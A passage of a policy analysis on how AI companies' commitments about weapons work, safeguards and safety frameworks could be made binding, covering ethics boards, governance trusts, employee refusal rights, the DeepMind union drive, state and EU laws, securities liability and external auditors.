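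A lab could also make a contract with someone other than the customer, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. It might agree to forfeit $300 million to a charity if it ever took weapons work. That penalty would outweigh the $200 million contract in the earlier example, even if the customer were certain to find a replacement. The charity would have to refuse to release the lab for a smaller payment. No leading lab is publicly known to have signed such an agreement.

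### Who controls the safeguards

A lab that runs its own safeguards can enforce its limits without waiting for a court. OpenAI says its cloud deployment lets it update the filters that check for forbidden uses, whereas Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

This kind of control changes the calculation in an awkward way. Suppose the safeguards prevent a fraction b of the harm while the lab does the work, and a replacement would have no safeguards. Withdrawing is then the better course only if

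R + (1 − b − p)D > L.

If D is $1,000 million, p is 0.8 and b is 0.3, the harm term is −$100 million, so on average the lab does more good by staying. Control over safeguards is therefore mostly an alternative to withdrawal. But that control still depends on the threat to withdraw, because a customer who knows the lab will never leave can keep asking it to loosen the filters.

The Pentagon has asked for AI models that rarely refuse requests. Hegseth's January 2026 memo told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in contract papers that the government had released. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording and that the document was an early draft. A government lawyer first confirmed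 that the document was the signed version, then told Biddle to disregard that confirmation.

Tillipman sees an unresolved conflict in OpenAI's deal, because the contract permits all lawful uses while OpenAI claims full discretion over filters that might block some of them. Altman told his staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept the company's safeguards "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer whatever the government wanted.

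The pressure may spread beyond the military. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause to stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies. A lab that rejected such a clause would risk losing civilian government contracts as well as defense contracts.

### Ethics committees with and without a veto

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The board could only advise, but in 2019 Axon followed its advice and agreed not to sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

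In the spring of 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The company's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine members of the ethics board resigned, and Axon paused the project.

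The resignations achieved what the vote had not, because they made it embarrassing for Axon to continue. In the model, they raised R. But the board could do this only once, and it lost its most determined members in the process. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council.

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called the test early field research, not a product launch, which is arguably consistent with the words "at this time". By then, Axon had followed the board's advice for more than six years, almost as long as Google kept its exclusions on weapons and surveillance.

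American universities and hospitals have review boards that can veto research on people. Under federal rules, managers may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has rejected. The government can also punish an institution that runs this system badly. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, regulators suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on human subjects.

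An AI company could give an ethics committee the same one-way power, but a company can usually dissolve a committee it created. Johns Hopkins could not abolish its review board and still receive federal research money.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can require more safeguards or halt a model's release. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

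OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had been examining its restructuring. Under these commitments, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. On paper, this keeps the financial loss from withdrawing out of the decision. The commitments would also be harder for OpenAI to abandon than its Charter, which it can revise by itself.

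The overseers are not very independent, however. When the new structure took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, which was initially about 26%. If halting a model cut the company's value by $50 billion, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion. The committee also deliberates in private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it approves releases because they are safe or because it approves everything.

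A legal power can be impossible to use in practice. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A committee that halted a valuable model might face a similar revolt from staff whose shares would fall in value, although the OpenAI dispute was not about withdrawing from a project.

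### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, may not directly hold Anthropic stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). They would therefore lose little of their own money if the company gave up a contract or delayed a model.

The company's October 2026 filing disclosed that its seven co-founders control one special share through a holding company. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except those board seats. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

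This arrangement protects the founders from shareholders who would prefer the revenue. It would have helped in February 2026, when Anthropic risked billions of dollars by refusing the Pentagon's terms. But it protects the founders just as well if they break a promise, because an outside shareholder who bought stock because of Anthropic's safety commitments could not outvote them.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on the founders, but it works slowly. It can replace directors who approve a bad decision, but it does not run the company and cannot by itself stop a training run. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force until February 2026, the board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but did not need its consent. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment even with the Trust in place.

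When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Fortune reports that those powers still have no end date but can be amended.

### A right to refuse, and a right to speak

If staff can refuse a project without losing their jobs, the lab may have to recruit replacements or deliver late. If a contract is worth $200 million to the lab and refusals add $60 million in staffing costs, keeping it is worth only $140 million. This lowers L, the amount the lab would lose by withdrawing. The effect is largest where skilled people are scarce.

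Medicine offers a precedent. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 lets people with a conscientious objection refuse to participate in abortions. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that this covered hands-on work but not supervising or supporting the colleagues who did it. AI companies would face a similar dispute over what the right covers. An engineer could easily refuse to join a team building software for drone swarms. But someone who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for every customer, including the military, so a right to refuse particular projects would not help them much.

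Staff can also raise R by telling outsiders about a broken promise. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. British law protects a wider range of workers who reveal crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health, and it cancels contract terms that would stop them. Neither law clearly protects an engineer who reveals only that a company has broken its own ethical principles.

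Some companies have used contracts to discourage such disclosures. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports.

DeepMind's contracts drew similar complaints this autumn. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among its London employees. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, had published terms that barred staff from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed new hires' contracts. Researchers want it to change the old contracts too. A clause can silence people even if the company never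 enforces it, since few will risk a lawsuit.

According to GovAI, Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible violations of its scaling policy and shares unredacted Risk Reports with employees who have ordinary clearance. Wide internal access makes a breach harder to hide, provided that employees who notice it have a way to report it.

### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind's British staff are trying to win some of these rights through collective bargaining. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognize them. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, lists three demands besides an end to Israeli and American military use of Google's AI:

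- Google should restore the exclusions on weapons and surveillance that it deleted in 2025.
- It should create an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Individual employees should be able to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

The union reported 98% support for the bid, but only CWU members at DeepMind had voted, so the figure shows little about what other staff thought.

Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). In November it agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

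By 1 December, about 1,200 London employees expected a ballot soon. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the union needs more votes in favor than against, and that organizers hope more than half the staff will vote. DeepMind's legal position is that the union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies employees work on.

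DeepMind has a good legal argument for not bargaining over military contracts. When British law compels an employer to recognize a union, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and over other subjects only if both sides agree. Google would therefore not have to discuss its military contracts even if the union won the ballot.

A recognized union could still press for more, because Google would have to meet it regularly and might concede a right to refuse work in return for cooperation on other matters. The union's strongest threat would be a strike, but British law protects strikers only in disputes mainly about employment, such as their terms or duties. A strike for a right to refuse work would fit that description better than a strike to end Google's contract with the Pentagon.

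The researchers have more bargaining power than most employees because they are hard to replace. Steinhorn writes that DeepMind worries about losing them and has had no layoffs for years. Liguori pointed out that Gemini needs continuous maintenance, but said the staff were not close to a strike. Organizers want to act now because they worry that automation may soon make researchers easier to replace.

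### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California, New York and the European Union have each given some legal force to the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. These laws concern catastrophic or "systemic" risks, so they would not have stopped Google from deleting its promises on weapons and surveillance.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
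|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| If a company breaks its framework | It violates the law | It violates the law | The breach can count against it when regulators check compliance with the Act |
| If it rewrites its framework | Allowed, but it must publish any major change with reasons within 30 days | Similar to California | Allowed, but it must explain the change to the EU's AI Office |
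| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a large developer manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a lab with a 90% chance of being replaced kept its pledge only if R exceeded $100 million, so one fine would be far too small to change its decision. An official finding that a company broke its commitments could do more damage than the fine.

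In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use the law against OpenAI, accusing it of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI denied it. The framework's wording was ambiguous, and OpenAI, which had written it and was the first to interpret it, read it as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

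A company can avoid much of this exposure by keeping its legal compliance document separate from its more ambitious promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, leaves California's SB 53 to a separate document. This is a sensible way to manage different legal definitions, and it also means that a breach of the voluntary policy does not automatically violate SB 53.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what they had promised. The legislature and the governor later agreed on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

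The EU's code of practice comes closest to a pause commitment with legal backing. Companies that sign its safety chapter must decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that level. Otherwise they must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still meet the AI Act's requirements, but it can show this in another way.

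A fine of up to 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover, could outweigh a large contract. The Act may also lower p, because it applies to every leading developer that sells in Europe. It has less effect on models that a lab keeps for internal use, and it exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

### Misleading customers and investors

Older laws can also punish a broken promise if people relied on it. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a company's false statement as deceptive when it is likely to affect what consumers buy. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. The settlement it finalized with Facebook in 2012 over broken privacy promises included no fine, but Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. To act against an AI lab for breaking a promise about weapons or training, the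 agency would also have to show that the promise mattered to people who bought a chatbot subscription.

Once a lab sells shares to the public, investors can sue it over materially false statements in its listing documents or later announcements. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors continue a lawsuit against Facebook for describing misuse of user data as a possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic had good reason to be careful about similar wording this autumn, when it revised its filing to say that AI had already accelerated its research.

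Securities law penalizes a company for misdescribing its safety promise, not for breaking it. Courts often dismiss general statements about ethics as too vague for an investor to rely on. A company can also warn in its filings that it may change its safety policy, which removes much of the legal risk of changing it. The law therefore helps deter secret breaches but does almost nothing to deter open ones.

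Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives directors some protection if they turn down profitable work. Delaware law lets stockholders of a listed company sue to enforce the balance if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A group of safety-minded investors could afford a stake that size. But directors have wide discretion over the balance, so a court would probably overrule them only in an extreme case.

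### Auditors and scorecards

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

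The auditors will therefore start work before they have a common standard to apply. They also depend on the companies that hire them. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less.

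AI companies could copy most of that design by paying into a common fund from which an independent body assigns auditors. Rechecking the results would be harder, because few people know how to evaluate an advanced model and there is no equivalent of measuring smoke from a chimney.

An earlier set of White House commitments had no auditor. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises on matters such as safety testing, security and research on AI's risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company against a detailed rubric, using only the company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was just over 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%.

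The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company could score zero by disclosing nothing, even if it guarded its weights well. According to the study, nobody created a way to monitor the promises or inform the public, and vague wording often made it unclear what would count as keeping them.

None of the eight commitments required a company to give up a contract or stop training. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to withdraw, because withdrawing would cost it far more than publishing a test report.

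### The risk that binding rules backfire

Binding rules can lock in mistakes. Anthropic's first scaling policy relied on a safety buffer that nobody could measure reliably, and a law preserving it would have been wasteful. NIH's rules on gene splicing would have held back useful research for decades if the agency had been unable to relax them. AI changes faster than biology did in the 1970s, so a detailed rule written now may soon be obsolete.

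Binding rules may also discourage companies from making commitments, since a company that can be fined for breaking its framework is safest with a vague one. GovAI makes a related argument about Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. It thinks being honest about real constraints is better than retaining a promise the company would not keep.

That argument is persuasive for insincere promises, because the public loses little without them. It is weaker for sincere promises that a lab might break under pressure, because a penalty could get the lab to keep them. Lawmakers can also set a minimum so that companies cannot avoid liability by promising nothing. SB 53 already lists subjects that every framework must cover, including how the company identifies dangerous abilities and secures its model weights. But it largely lets each company choose its own standard of safety, so a framework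 can cover every subject and still promise little.

A rule can be open to revision without being easy to escape. In their 1977 paper, Kydland and Prescott suggested that new economic policy rules take effect only after a two-year delay, so that policymakers could not change them to suit immediate circumstances. Similarly, AI law could let a company strengthen its safety framework at once but make it wait before weakening it. An independent body could approve urgent corrections.

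A two-year wait would probably be too long for AI, but even a few months would change a company's choices. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. With a 90-day wait, Anthropic would have had to meet the original standard, delay the model or persuade someone outside the company that the standard was wrong.
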